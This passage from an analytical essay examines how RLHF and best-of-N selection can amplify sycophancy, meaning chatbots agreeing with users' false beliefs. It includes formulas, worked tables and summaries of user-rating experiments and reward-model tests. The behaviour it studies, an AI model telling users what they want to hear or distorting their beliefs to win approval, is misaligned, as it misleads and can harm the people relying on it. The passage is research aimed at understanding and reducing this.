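Gaikwad's lower bound on the loss still holds, but it shrinks towards zero while the real loss does not. The theorem about the flag fails. A majority vote shows which answer raters favor, and the flag shows which prompts are hard, but neither shows whether the raters favor the truth.

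Both results hold in a simpler version where raters lean towards the better answer in both worlds, and the two worlds differ only in which answer is better. The 115,000 comparisons are therefore enough only if someone already knows that raters lean towards the truth on false-belief prompts.

Research on learning from mislabelled data makes the same kind of assumption. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) traces it to work by Angluin and Laird in 1988, which required fewer than half the labels to be wrong. If people label most wolves as dogs, more labels will not teach a learner what a wolf is. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2013) gives conditions under which a learner can recover the true classes, one of which is essentially that most of the labels are correct.

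Mostly correct labels are not enough to recover the truth if the errors are concentrated on certain inputs. *Convex and Non-convex Approaches for Statistical Inference with Class-Conditional Noisy Labels* (2019) shows that if the error rate can vary with both the input and the true label, different truths can produce the same observed labels. Ratings could have this problem if raters were reliable on most prompts but unreliable on those where the user is mistaken.

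*The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by treating human feedback as a channel that can carry only a limited amount of information. Its lower bound on error does not depend on the number of comparisons, so collecting more at the same channel capacity cannot remove the error. Independently checking one fact about antibiotics would distinguish Gaikwad's two worlds, because that fact differs between them.

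### How training enlarges a small preference

Suppose the reward model has learned the raters' preference exactly, and that the base policy gives truthful and agreeable answers equally often. If 55% of raters prefer the agreeable answer, its Bradley-Terry score is higher by about 0.20. Training multiplies the odds of an agreeable answer by $e^{0.20\beta}$, which is the same as raising the raters' own odds to the power $\beta$:

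$$\frac{\pi^{*}(\text{agreeable})}{\pi^{*}(\text{truthful})} = \left(\frac{0.55}{0.45}\right)^{\beta}.$$

The trained model agrees in 55% of its answers at $\beta = 1$, matching the raters, and in about 88% at $\beta = 10$.

| Raters who prefer the agreeable answer | Agreeable answers at $\beta = 1$ | At $\beta = 10$ | At $\beta = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 45% | 12% | below 0.01% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
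| 52% | 52% | 69% | 99.97% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | above 99.99% |

The larger values of $\beta$ are realistic. Slocum and colleagues, who derive the same power law, report that developers usually multiply the KL penalty by a number between 0.01 and 0.1, which puts $\beta$ between 10 and 100 in the notation used here. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey, explains that with no penalty, the best policy always gives the answer with the highest reward, however small its lead.

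Training exaggerates a small lead whether the truthful or the agreeable answer has it, so the result depends mostly on which answer leads. If 55% of raters prefer the truthful answer, the model gives it about 88% of the time at $\beta = 10$. Slocum and colleagues mainly worry that training suppresses minority opinions, but point out that exaggerating the majority preference can help when the minority votes are random errors. On a false-belief prompt, training could therefore turn a weak preference for the truth into a reliable habit of correcting the user.

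Shapira and colleagues give a general formula for cases where the wordings of each kind of answer have different scores. Let $A(x,y)$ be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it does not. Training changes the share of agreeable answers by

$$P^{*}(A=1) - P_{\text{base}}(A=1) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\big(A,\ e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z(x)}.$$

The covariance is positive if, among the base policy's answers, those that agree tend to have larger values of $e^{\beta r}$. Because $A$ is either 0 or 1, the formula can be written in terms of averages:

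$$P^{*}(A=1) - P_{\text{base}}(A=1) = \frac{p_A\, p_T\,(m_A - m_T)}{Z(x)}.$$

Here $p_A$ and $p_T$ are the base policy's shares of agreeable and truthful answers, and $m_A$ and $m_T$ are the averages of $e^{\beta r}$ in the two groups. In the 55% example at $\beta = 1$, both shares are 0.5. If the truthful answer scores zero, $m_T$ is 1, $m_A$ is 1.222 and $Z$ is 1.111. The formula then gives an increase of 0.05, so the share of agreeable answers rises from 50% to 55%.

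Training thus makes agreement more common exactly when $m_A$ is greater than $m_T$.

### The average gap predicts only weak optimisation

When $\beta$ is small, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1 + \beta r$, and the formula reduces to

$$P^{*}(A=1) - P_{\text{base}}(A=1) \approx \beta\, p_A\, p_T \times (\text{reward gap}).$$

A positive reward gap therefore makes agreement more common under weak optimisation. At $\beta = 0.1$, the gap of 0.20 raises agreement from 50% to 50.5%. Shapira and colleagues prove that if this effect is positive on average over a set of prompts, sycophancy rises for every $\beta$ up to some threshold. The theorem does not specify how large the threshold is, and above it sycophancy can fall instead.

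They construct a case in which a few truthful answers score exceptionally well. Suppose every agreeable answer scores 1. Nine in ten truthful answers score 0, and the tenth, which perhaps explains the mistake kindly and suggests something that does relieve a cold, scores 3. Truthful answers average only 0.3, so the reward gap is 0.7 in favor of agreement. If the two kinds of answer start out equally likely, the share of agreeable answers rises to 55% at $\beta = 0.5$ but falls to 15% by $\beta = 2$. This happens because strong optimisation concentrates on the truthful answers that score 3, and those that score 0 no longer matter.

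The reverse can also happen. A reward that favors truth on average can still produce a sycophantic model under strong optimisation if one in ten agreeable answers is unusually charming and the other agreeable answers are poor. Developers who measure only average rewards would miss both cases.

### Best-of-N depends on the order of the scores

To analyse best-of-N selection, let $U_x(y)$ be the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher than an answer $y$. If $y$ is one of the $N$ answers drawn, it wins when none of the other $N-1$ beats it, which happens with probability $U_x(y)^{N-1}$. Shapira and colleagues derive from this that selection changes the share of agreeable answers by

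$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\big(A,\ U_x^{\,N-1}\big).$$

As with training, agreement becomes more common when agreeable answers are overrepresented among the highest-scoring ones. The formula assumes that no two answers tie for the top score.

Best-of-$N$ selection returns the highest-scoring answer, however small its lead. Doubling every score therefore doesn't change which answer it returns, although in training it has the same effect as doubling $\beta$. Suppose truthful and agreeable answers are equally common, and every agreeable answer scores slightly higher than every truthful one. Best-of-$N$ then returns a truthful answer only if all $N$ draws are truthful. With four draws, it returns an agreeable answer 94% of the time, whether the gap is 0.20 or 0.0002.

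Scores for the two kinds of answer usually overlap, which weakens the effect. If each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and agreeable answers average 0.20 higher, the system agrees with the user about 55% of the time with four draws and 62% with a hundred. The spread of scores within each group therefore matters as much as the gap between the groups' averages.

### Why the average win rate can mislead

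Developers might hope to predict the direction from a simpler number, the share of comparisons that agreeable answers win. Shapira and colleagues show why this can fail. They start with mixed pairs, each made up of one agreeable answer and one truthful answer to the same prompt. For each pair they take the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the agreeable answer, and then they average over pairs:

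$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_A,\,y_T}\left[\ln\frac{P(y_A \text{ preferred to } y_T)}{P(y_T \text{ preferred to } y_A)}\right].$$

They call $B$ the mixed-pair bias. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters correctly and the data are unlimited, $B$ equals the reward gap. This is because each pair's log-odds are then the difference between its two scores, so their average is the difference between the groups' average scores.

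Log-odds give extra weight to decisive wins. Suppose all agreeable answers have the same score. They beat nine out of ten truthful answers 55% of the time, but the tenth only 10% of the time. Their overall win rate is

$$0.9 \times 0.55 + 0.1 \times 0.10 = 50.5\%.$$

Raters therefore choose agreement slightly more often than truth. But each narrow win contributes about 0.20 to $B$ before averaging, while the decisive loss contributes about −2.20:

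$$B = 0.9 \times 0.20 + 0.1 \times (-2.20) \approx -0.04.$$

The reward gap is negative, so on average the reward favors truth even though agreement wins most of the comparisons.

The original proof in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* puts the outlier on the other side, with a few agreeable answers that raters strongly dislike. The win rate and the reward gap can be the same in both cases, but training from equal odds gives very different results:

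| | Agreement's win rate | Reward gap | Agreeable answers at $\beta = 1$ | At $\beta = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One truthful answer in ten is very popular | 50.5% | −0.04 | 38% | almost 0% |
| One agreeable answer in ten is very unpopular | 50.5% | −0.04 | 53% | 87% |

Training teaches the model to copy the very popular truthful answer and avoid the very unpopular agreeable one. In the second case, once the model has dropped that unpopular answer, the remaining agreeable answers still beat the truthful ones 55% of the time. A small negative reward gap is therefore only weak evidence that training won't favour agreeable answers. To predict what strong optimisation will do, we need to know the distribution of scores, especially the highest ones.

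The link between $B$ and the reward gap also weakens when no set of scores can reproduce the raters' choices. Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds that one answer beats a second, plus the log-odds that the second beats a third, must equal the log-odds that the first beats the third. People's choices need not obey this rule. Shapira and colleagues construct an example with four answers that breaks it. Its $B$ is 0.32 in favor of agreement, but the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores favor truth by 0.07.

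They also prove how small the misfit must be to rule this out. Suppose all the real and fitted win rates on mixed pairs lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, and the fitted rates are wrong by $e$ on average. The reward gap is then at least $B - e/(\delta(1-\delta))$. If the win rates range from 10% to 90% and $B$ is 0.20, which is a preference of about 55% to 45%, the theorem guarantees that the reward favors agreement only when the average error is below 1.8 percentage points. Larger errors don't necessarily reverse the sign, but when the preference is this small, a small error is enough to lose the guarantee.

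### How far a confident base policy resists

The product $p_A p_T$ in the formula for training is largest when the base policy is evenly split and close to zero when it nearly always gives the same kind of answer. Training at moderate $\beta$ therefore changes a confident base policy very little. This protection weakens as $\beta$ increases, because $m_A$ grows exponentially with $\beta$.

Suppose the base policy corrects the user 99% of the time and the agreeable answer has the 0.20 lead from the 55% example. The model agrees in 1.2% of its answers at $\beta = 1$, in 7% at $\beta = 10$, and in half at about $\beta = 23$. If the base policy corrects 99.9% of users, the model agrees half the time at about $\beta = 34$. Each tenfold reduction in the initial rate of agreement raises this threshold by roughly 11, so with $\beta$ near 100 even a very confident model would usually agree. Only an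 answer that the base policy never gives remains ruled out, because multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero.

The relevant confidence is the one the model has after reading the user's false belief. If a model answers a neutral question about antibiotics correctly 99% of the time but corrects only 70% of users who say they are taking antibiotics for a cold, its starting point is 70%.

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) adds that the base odds between two particular answers are usually lopsided. A response's probability tends to fall exponentially with its length, so a short answer can be far more likely than a long one for reasons unrelated to content. If the base policy favors one answer by 99 to 1, that imbalance can outweigh the raters' preference and nearly eliminate the other answer. Adding up the probabilities of all the wordings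 of each kind of answer removes some of the imbalance, but a model that rarely corrects users will change only if the reward strongly favors truth.

### What finite data and imperfect training change

Shapira and colleagues' theorems about training assume that the reward model has learned from unlimited comparisons and can represent any pattern of scores, and that training finds the exact best policy. Real reward models learn from limited data, and real training only approximates the best policy. The best-of-N formula describes the selection step exactly, so it needs no assumption about training. When Shapira and colleagues ran tests with public reward models, increasing $N$ moved the rate of sycophancy in the direction that the measured reward gap predicted. They also derive a penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing it.

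A small dataset can favor agreeable answers even when most raters prefer truthful ones. Suppose 52% of raters prefer truthful answers, and the developers collect 1,000 comparisons on false-belief prompts. There is about a one in ten chance that most of those comparisons favor the agreeable answer. If 51% of them do, and the reward model reproduces that split, a model that starts out equally likely to give either answer will, after training, give the agreeable one 60% of the time at $\beta = 10$ and 98% of the time at $\beta = 100$.

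## Do people rate truthful and agreeable answers alike?

The tie argument holds only if people rate truthful and agreeable answers the same on at least some false-belief prompts. In experiments, people often prefer one kind of answer, but which kind depends on the rater, the topic and how obvious the flattery is. People can prefer the agreeable answer because they like flattery, but someone who wants only the truth can also prefer it if they share the user's false belief.

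### How a rater who wants the truth can reward agreement

Suppose the user with the cold is 80% sure that antibiotics will cure it, and the chatbot answers that they won't. The user treats this answer as evidence. They think the chatbot is four times likelier to give it if antibiotics don't cure colds than if they do. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs, divides the odds in favor of the belief by four:

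$$\frac{0.8}{0.2} \times \frac{1}{4} = 1.$$

Odds of 1 mean the user now gives the belief a 50% chance of being true. If they rate each answer by how likely they think it is to be true, the truthful and agreeable answers get the same rating. The user reasoned correctly but started out too confident in a false belief.

A user who expects a chatbot to be right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question would weight its answer by a factor of four, because 0.8/0.2 is 4. The two answers therefore tie when users trust the chatbot exactly as much as their own belief. The table shows how sure a user remains of the false belief after a correction. Users who remain more than 50% sure rate the agreeable answer higher.

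| Initial confidence in the false belief | Expects the chatbot to be right 60% of the time | 80% of the time | 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 27% | 7% |
| 80% | 73% | 50% | 17% |
| 95% | 93% | 83% | 50% |

Independent evidence can outweigh a strong belief. If the user who was 80% confident checked their belief about colds in a source they expected to be right 99% of the time, and it contradicted them, their confidence would fall to about 4%.

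A user who rates the chatbot as a whole, rather than the claim, can rate corrections even lower. Suppose the user who is 80% sure of their belief thinks the chatbot is equally likely to be a good one, which is right 90% of the time, or a poor one, which guesses. They expect a good chatbot to agree with them 74% of the time and a poor one to agree half the time. If the chatbot agrees, their estimate of the chance that it is good rises from 50% to 60%. If it corrects them, they become less sure of their belief, but their estimate also falls to 34%.

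In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), an experiment with novices solving technical problems, one participant put a mistaken theory about a machine-learning task to a chatbot designed to be less sycophantic. The chatbot told them that the problem was overfitting, meaning that a model has learned its training examples too closely to do well on new ones. The participant still disagreed at the end, and rated the chatbot low on reliability for that reason.

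*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), by the economist Canice Prendergast, analyzes a similar problem in firms. In his model, a manager cannot observe the truth directly, so they judge a worker's report partly by comparing it with their own information. A worker whose pay depends on that judgement gains by reporting what they think the manager believes, even though the manager wants honest information. Stronger incentives encourage the worker to put more effort into finding things out, but also to conform, so a firm may do better with weaker incentives.

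A chatbot trained on users' ratings is like the worker, with the reward in place of pay. The main difference is that Prendergast's manager has noisy but useful information, so comparing the worker's report with it is a reasonable test of the worker. On a false-belief prompt, the user's information is wrong, so a user who makes the same comparison rates the correct answer lower.

### What crowd-workers preferred

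In 2023, Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of this preference in HH-RLHF, the public collection of human comparisons. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from its helpfulness section and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or more assertive. They then fitted a logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight and predicts the human choice from the weighted sum:

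$$P(\text{first answer preferred}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{23} \alpha_i \phi_i\Big).$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if the first answer has more of feature $i$ than the second, −1 if it has less and 0 if they have the same amount, and $\alpha_i$ is the feature's weight. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in comparisons that were not used to fit it. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, correctly predicted about 72%.

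Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views, and also if it was truthful. No single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. When they varied the details of the analysis, matching the user's views was always among the most predictive features, though not always the top one.

On a false-belief prompt, one answer gains from being truthful and the other from agreeing with the user. If each quality is worth between zero and six points and the answers are otherwise alike, the regression predicts a near tie, with between 44% and 56% of raters choosing the truthful answer. This prediction relies on the strong assumption that agreement has the same weight whether the user is right or wrong. The estimated weight may mostly reflect ordinary prompts on which agreeing was harmless or correct.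 The regression also relies on GPT-4's labels for which answer was more truthful.

Sharma and colleagues tested false beliefs more directly with 266 misconceptions. About half came from a podcast that debunks health fads and from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. GPT-4 proposed the rest, which the researchers then examined. In each prompt, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. Five crowd-workers judged each pair of answers, choosing between one that corrected the user with an explanation and one that convincingly endorsed the mistake.

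The crowd-workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. The researchers measured difficulty by the probability that Anthropic's Claude 2 model assigned to each misconception being true. If the misconceptions it rated more probable also seem more plausible to people, the result is roughly what the Bayesian example predicts, because a rater who finds the false claim plausible needs stronger evidence to prefer the correction.

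The test made the truth harder to pick out than it might be in ordinary use, because the researchers used a reward model to select persuasive endorsements from 4,096 generated candidates and barred raters from looking anything up. It also made the truth easier to pick out by including explanations with the corrections and using raters who were not the users who held the beliefs, which Sharma and colleagues expected to make the feedback more reliable. When they had a reward model score answers to the same misconceptions, corrections without explanations did much worse than explained ones, but the human test did not include unexplained corrections.

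The test is therefore evidence against the idea that people generally rate truthful and agreeable answers alike. Independent raters can favor truthful answers even when they cannot check them, presumably because they know something about the subject or can judge the explanation. But the test provides little evidence about how users who already believe a claim would rate a short answer contradicting it.

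### What users prefer when they may be in the wrong

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three experiments in which 2,405 participants judged answers about themselves. In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four personal conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum where readers vote on who is in the wrong. Each participant took the place of the person the readers had blamed, then read a reply that either approved of their conduct or told them they were at fault. In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that the researchers had set either to endorse the participant's actions or not to.

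Participants rated the approving replies higher in all three experiments. The table gives the estimated advantage in points on a seven-point scale. "Performance trust" is trust in the adviser's competence, and "moral trust" is trust in its integrity.

| What participants rated | Imagined conflict, with friendly or neutral wording (804 people) | Imagined conflict, with the reply attributed to an AI or a human (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
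|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Performance trust | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Moral trust | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

For the live chat, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in quality runs from 0.27 to 0.66. With 800 people, this implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 points in individual ratings. If the ratings are normally distributed, a random rating of the approving chatbot would be higher than a random rating of the other chatbot about 59% of the time. If people comparing answers side by side also chose the agreeable one 59% of the time, and a reward model learned that split, training with $\beta = 10$ would raise the share of a model's answers that agree with the user from 50% to about 97%.

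Participants often called the sycophantic chatbots "objective", "fair" or "honest", so they may not have seen themselves as rewarding flattery. Those who got approval were also more certain afterwards that they had been in the right, by 1.03 points in the live chat and by 1.55 and 2.07 points in the imagined conflicts. An answer can therefore raise its own rating by strengthening the belief the user judges it by.

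These experiments tested approval of people's conduct and used a community's verdict to determine who was in the wrong. Learning that you treated a friend badly may feel like an accusation in a way that learning about viruses does not. Cheng and colleagues also had no neutral condition, partly because readers often took neutral replies as approval, so we can't tell from the ratings how much of the difference came from liking approval and how much from disliking criticism.

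### Thumbs ratings in real conversations

Ratings from ordinary use are less artificial than those from an experiment. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) sampled more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's Claude chatbot had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. They used automated classifiers to flag conversations with a moderate or severe risk of what they call disempowerment. One type of risk is reality distortion, in which a conversation could lead a user to form false beliefs, for example when the chatbot confirms a user's elaborate story of persecution.

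Users gave a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average to conversations flagged for each type of risk the researchers measured, and this pattern was consistent across subjects. The share was also above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs because of the chatbot. But it was well below average when they appeared to have acted against their own values or judgement, for example by sending a chatbot-written message that no longer felt like theirs. The researchers attribute the low ratings to regret, which users often expressed in these conversations.

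This contrast resembles the one between shoppers' ratings before and after they learned what they had bought. A user who sends a disastrous message may find out within the hour that it was a mistake. But in a separate group of about 50 cases where Claude users had come to believe conspiracy theories and similar distortions, most users still believed them and expressed no regret, so they had no reason to give the conversation a thumbs-down.

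The data cannot show that agreement caused the higher ratings. Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a correction. People who have long, personal conversations with a chatbot may like it more regardless of what it says, and those who leave a rating may differ from those who don't. The low ratings after regret also partly result from the method, since the classifiers could detect harm only when a user acknowledged it in the same conversation. Still, the study provides some evidence against the idea that users generally notice answers that distort their beliefs and rate them lower.

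### When users mark sycophancy down

Other experiments found the opposite preference. Carro (2024), in *Flattering to Deceive*, asked 100 people three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. Half used standard ChatGPT, and the other half used a version instructed to agree with whatever they suggested. Participants gave an initial answer, consulted the chatbot and then gave a final answer. They had to use the chatbot for the first question but could ignore it for the other two.

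Of the 50 people with standard ChatGPT, 47 used it and followed its answers throughout, compared with 29 of the 50 with the sycophantic version. Self-reported trust rose in the first group and fell in the second. However, Carro acknowledges that the sycophancy was highly exaggerated. She also excluded 70 other participants, some because they hadn't followed the instructions and others because the sycophantic chatbot had answered accurately instead of agreeing with them. The results may therefore overstate how readily people reject the subtler agreement of an ordinary chatbot.

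A much larger experiment used less extreme versions. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 participants ten decisions each from a set of 30, including investment choices, forecasts and sharing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided without help, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one that the researchers had prompted to be more sycophantic. Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. They were also less willing to use it again, though the evidence for this difference was weaker.

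But the ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the participant's leaning than one that opposed it. For the more sycophantic chatbot, the difference was 59 points. The experiment therefore shows that people dislike sycophancy beyond the usual level, not that they prefer to be contradicted. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already give close to the amount of validation that users like best.

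Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, also tested the other direction. They compared four versions of one model: one instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement, one with no special instructions, and two instructed to be sycophantic to different degrees. When a simulated user kept pressing for wrong answers, the accuracy-first version answered correctly 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version without special instructions and 8.7% for the most sycophantic one.

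The ratings followed a different order. About 200 people discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions, and about 200 others got feedback from one on emails they had drafted. Participants rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and trusted it less than the version without special instructions. The two sycophantic versions' scores did not differ significantly from those of the version without special instructions. But each study had only about 50 people per version, so the researchers could have missed small differences.

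A single curve could account for most of these results. Ratings might be highest, and roughly flat, around the behavior of current models, and lower when a chatbot challenges users more than they are used to or agrees with them excessively. The studies would then not conflict, because Cheng and colleagues compared the two ends of the curve, approval and disapproval, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared the middle with one end. This is a guess, since none of the studies measured the whole curve on the same task.

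### People punish the flattery they notice

People also react differently to agreement and to flattery. Sun (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, varied them separately in an experiment with 224 people. For each participant, the chatbot either changed its position to match theirs or kept its own, and its tone was either complimentary or neutral. Changing its position made people trust the chatbot less when it was complimentary and more when it was neutral.

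*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), which developed a questionnaire for measuring how sycophantic people find a chatbot, reports similar evidence. The more fawning people found a chatbot, the less they trusted it and the worse they thought its information was, with correlations of roughly −0.3. Finding that it agreed uncritically had almost no relationship with trust (−0.01 and 0.02), while excitement had a positive one (about 0.25). These figures concern people's impressions in personal and moral conversations, and cannot establish what caused the ratings. But they suggest that raters can recognize uncritical agreement without rating the chatbot lower for it, which would produce something close to the tie in the argument.

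Many users do not recognize sycophancy. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, novices who used the less sycophantic chatbot reported getting more alternative ideas and improving more at the task. But the study concluded that users were largely unaware of how sycophancy had affected the chatbot's answers. They attributed differences between answers to the nature of the task or to how they had written their prompts.

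Public complaints can mislead us about how users rate answers. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analyzed online discussions of ChatGPT's sycophancy and found serious concerns about its effects in about 9.5% of them and complaints about lost trust in about 1.3%. Some users welcomed the validation and compared it to a psychotherapy technique. People who write about sycophancy have already noticed it, so we can learn little from them about users who accept a plausible false answer and click the thumbs-up.

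When a prompt contains a false belief, an answer can agree with it without flattering the user. For example, a statement that antibiotics should bring improvement within a few days sounds like ordinary medical information.

### Does the ability to check explain the difference?

Users could rate agreeable answers higher when they can't check them and lower when they can. This would fit the contrast between personal conflicts and questions about Napoleon, since only the latter have answers that users can look up.

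| | Who rated, and what | What they could check | Which they favored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Outsiders, answers to misconceptions | Nothing beyond what they knew | The correction, usually |
| Cheng and colleagues | Users, replies about their conduct | No fact to look up | Approval |
| Naveed and Fain | Users, policy discussions and email feedback | Little with a definite answer | Any version except the accuracy-first one |
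| Carro | Users, help with factual questions | Half saw the correct answers | The standard chatbot |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Users, help with decisions | Some tasks had a correct answer | The less sycophantic chatbot |

The studies also differ in tone, strength of sycophancy and stakes, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of checking. Carro's experiment offers a better comparison because she showed half of each group the correct answer after each question. Among people who used the sycophantic chatbot, self-reported trust fell significantly for those who saw the answers (p = 0.0016) but not for those who didn't (p = 0.26).

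This is weak evidence that checking matters, because each subgroup had only about 25 people, and a significant result in one but not the other does not show that the two differ. Their behavior differed less. Sixteen of those who never saw the answers used the sycophantic chatbot and followed it throughout, compared with 13 of those who saw them, a difference that could easily be chance.

Many participants also distrusted the chatbot without seeing the correct answers. Of the 16 who followed it throughout, 15 said its responses were not reliable or accurate, and 12 explained that it tended to agree with them. Carro concludes that users can lose trust in a sycophantic chatbot without finding out that it was wrong. But all 16 kept following it, so an engineer who looked only at their usage would have counted them as satisfied.

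Sycophancy therefore seems to lose approval in at least two ways. Users can check the answer and find that it is false, as the shoppers did, or they can notice that the chatbot agrees with everything. Users who already know the subject can spot a false answer without checking, which would explain why Sharma and colleagues' crowd-workers usually chose the correction even though they couldn't look anything up. A cleaner test would show users the same pair of neutrally worded answers to a prompt that states a false factual belief, and randomly choose which users see reliable evidence before rating them. If checking explains the difference, the preference for truth should appear mainly among users who saw the evidence.

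### Are users more biased than outside raters?

If shared misconceptions cause much of the bias, as Shapira and colleagues conjecture, people should favor agreeable answers most when they rate their own conversations. The Bayesian example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose every user who asks about antibiotics for a cold is 90% sure that they work, and a correction cuts the odds of that belief by a factor of four. These users are still 69% sure after the correction, so they all prefer the agreeable answer. If 30% of outside raters start out equally sure that antibiotics work and the rest know that they don't, 70% of outside raters prefer the truthful answer.

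This calculation leaves out motives, which could widen or narrow the gap. Users have pride at stake as well as beliefs. But a user with a real illness has more reason to look for the truth than a crowd-worker paid to get through a list, and only the user finds out what happens next.

Cheng and colleagues' results are not a fair test of the conjecture, though they may seem to contradict it. Approval raised quality ratings by 0.46 points when people discussed their own conflicts and by 0.64 and 0.90 points when they imagined someone else's. But participants in the imagined conflicts rated the replies from the user's point of view, so they were not outsiders in the relevant sense. They also read a single reply about a case where the community had blamed the user, while the others had a live conversation about a conflict nobody had voted on.

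These experiments therefore do not test the conjecture. A test would require users and unrelated people to rate the same answers to prompts in which the users expressed false beliefs. Asking everyone beforehand what they believed would help explain any difference between the two groups' ratings. If people who knew that antibiotics do not cure colds still chose the agreeable answer, a shared misconception could not explain their choice, and better information about colds would not change it.

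## Do reward models score truthful answers above agreeable ones?

Raters' choices affect a chat model's training only through the reward model, which has to generalize from those choices to answers nobody has rated. It may do better than the raters if it averages out their mistakes, or worse if it learns a shortcut, such as giving a higher score to any answer that agrees with the user. So we can't tell from people's preferences alone how the reward model scores the two antibiotics answers.

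### Two meanings of accuracy

Researchers usually test a reward model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, after labelling one answer in each pair as better. The model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which the better answer gets the higher score:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } r(x, y_{\text{better}}) > r(x, y_{\text{worse}})}{\text{number of pairs}}.$$

Random scores would give an accuracy of 50%. "Better" can mean that people preferred the answer or that it is factually correct, and a model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If most raters chose the agreeable antibiotics answer, a reward model that scores the truthful answer higher gets this pair wrong on preference accuracy but right on correctness accuracy.

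*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark that measures how well reward models predict human preferences and how well they identify correct answers. The preference half contains 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people submit a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. Because voters write their own prompts, a voter whose prompt contains a false belief probably holds that belief. A reward model could then raise its preference accuracy by favoring answers that agree with that belief.

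For the correctness half, Frick and colleagues took questions from existing tests of general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following. Four language models each answered every question 32 times, and the researchers paired correct answers with incorrect ones from the same model. They assume that human experts would always prefer the correct answer, but a user who is mistaken may not.

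Preference accuracy also has a ceiling, because people disagree. In HH-RLHF, two raters disagree on about 37% of response pairs. If raters split in the same proportion on every pair, 75.5% of them would choose the majority's answer, so a perfect predictor would match a single rater's vote 75.5% of the time. If the splits vary from pair to pair, the ceiling is lower. Correctness accuracy can reach 100% when the labels are right.

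Neither measure reflects how far apart the scores are. As with win rates, truthful answers can score higher in most pairs even when agreeable answers have the higher average score.

### Scores on false-belief prompts

In a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues, crowd-workers who judged 266 misconceptions usually chose the correction. The researchers also tested the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 on the same misconceptions. That preference model was trained on human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness.

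The results depended heavily on how the correction was written. When it was just a statement that the user was wrong, the agreeable answer scored higher for 95% of the misconceptions. When the correction also explained the mistake, it usually scored higher, although the agreeable answer still scored higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Both kinds of correction were true, so the preference model was rewarding something in the explanation besides the truth of the conclusion.

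But the agreeable answers had an advantage, because a different preference model had picked each one as the best of 4,096 candidates. Sharma and colleagues describe no similar selection for the corrections. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 4,096 answers lies about 3.6 standard deviations above the average. The Claude 2 preference model would also have scored these answers highly, to the extent that it rewarded the same qualities. The 95% figure therefore compares unusually persuasive agreement with plain correction, and is weak evidence about typical answers. The 45% figure is also imprecise. The researchers sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty. If the levels were equal in size, the hardest contained about 33 misconceptions, which would give a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way.

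Shapira and colleagues used prompts in which a user either added a tentative guess to a factual question ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure") or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when instructed to support the user and 64 when instructed to put accuracy first. Three public reward models then scored all 128 answers.

The three reward models usually did not favor agreeable answers, but on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, agreeable answers had the higher average score. This proportion was similar for all three models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

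Sampling error could account for some of these exceptions. With 64 answers of each kind, the measured gap has a standard error of about 0.18 within-group standard deviations. Even if every prompt had a true gap of 0.05 to 0.09 in favor of truthful answers, the measured gap would favor agreeable ones on 30 to 40% of prompts by chance. But the measured gaps can't be pure noise, because they also predicted which way best-of-N selection would move answers from a different language model.

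The percentages have other limitations. In one of the prompt templates, the user suggests the correct answer, so if the percentages include those prompts, some of the answers that agreed with the user were correct. The reward models were also small (0.4 to 7 billion parameters), and Shapira and colleagues note that deployed systems often use much larger ones that are not public.

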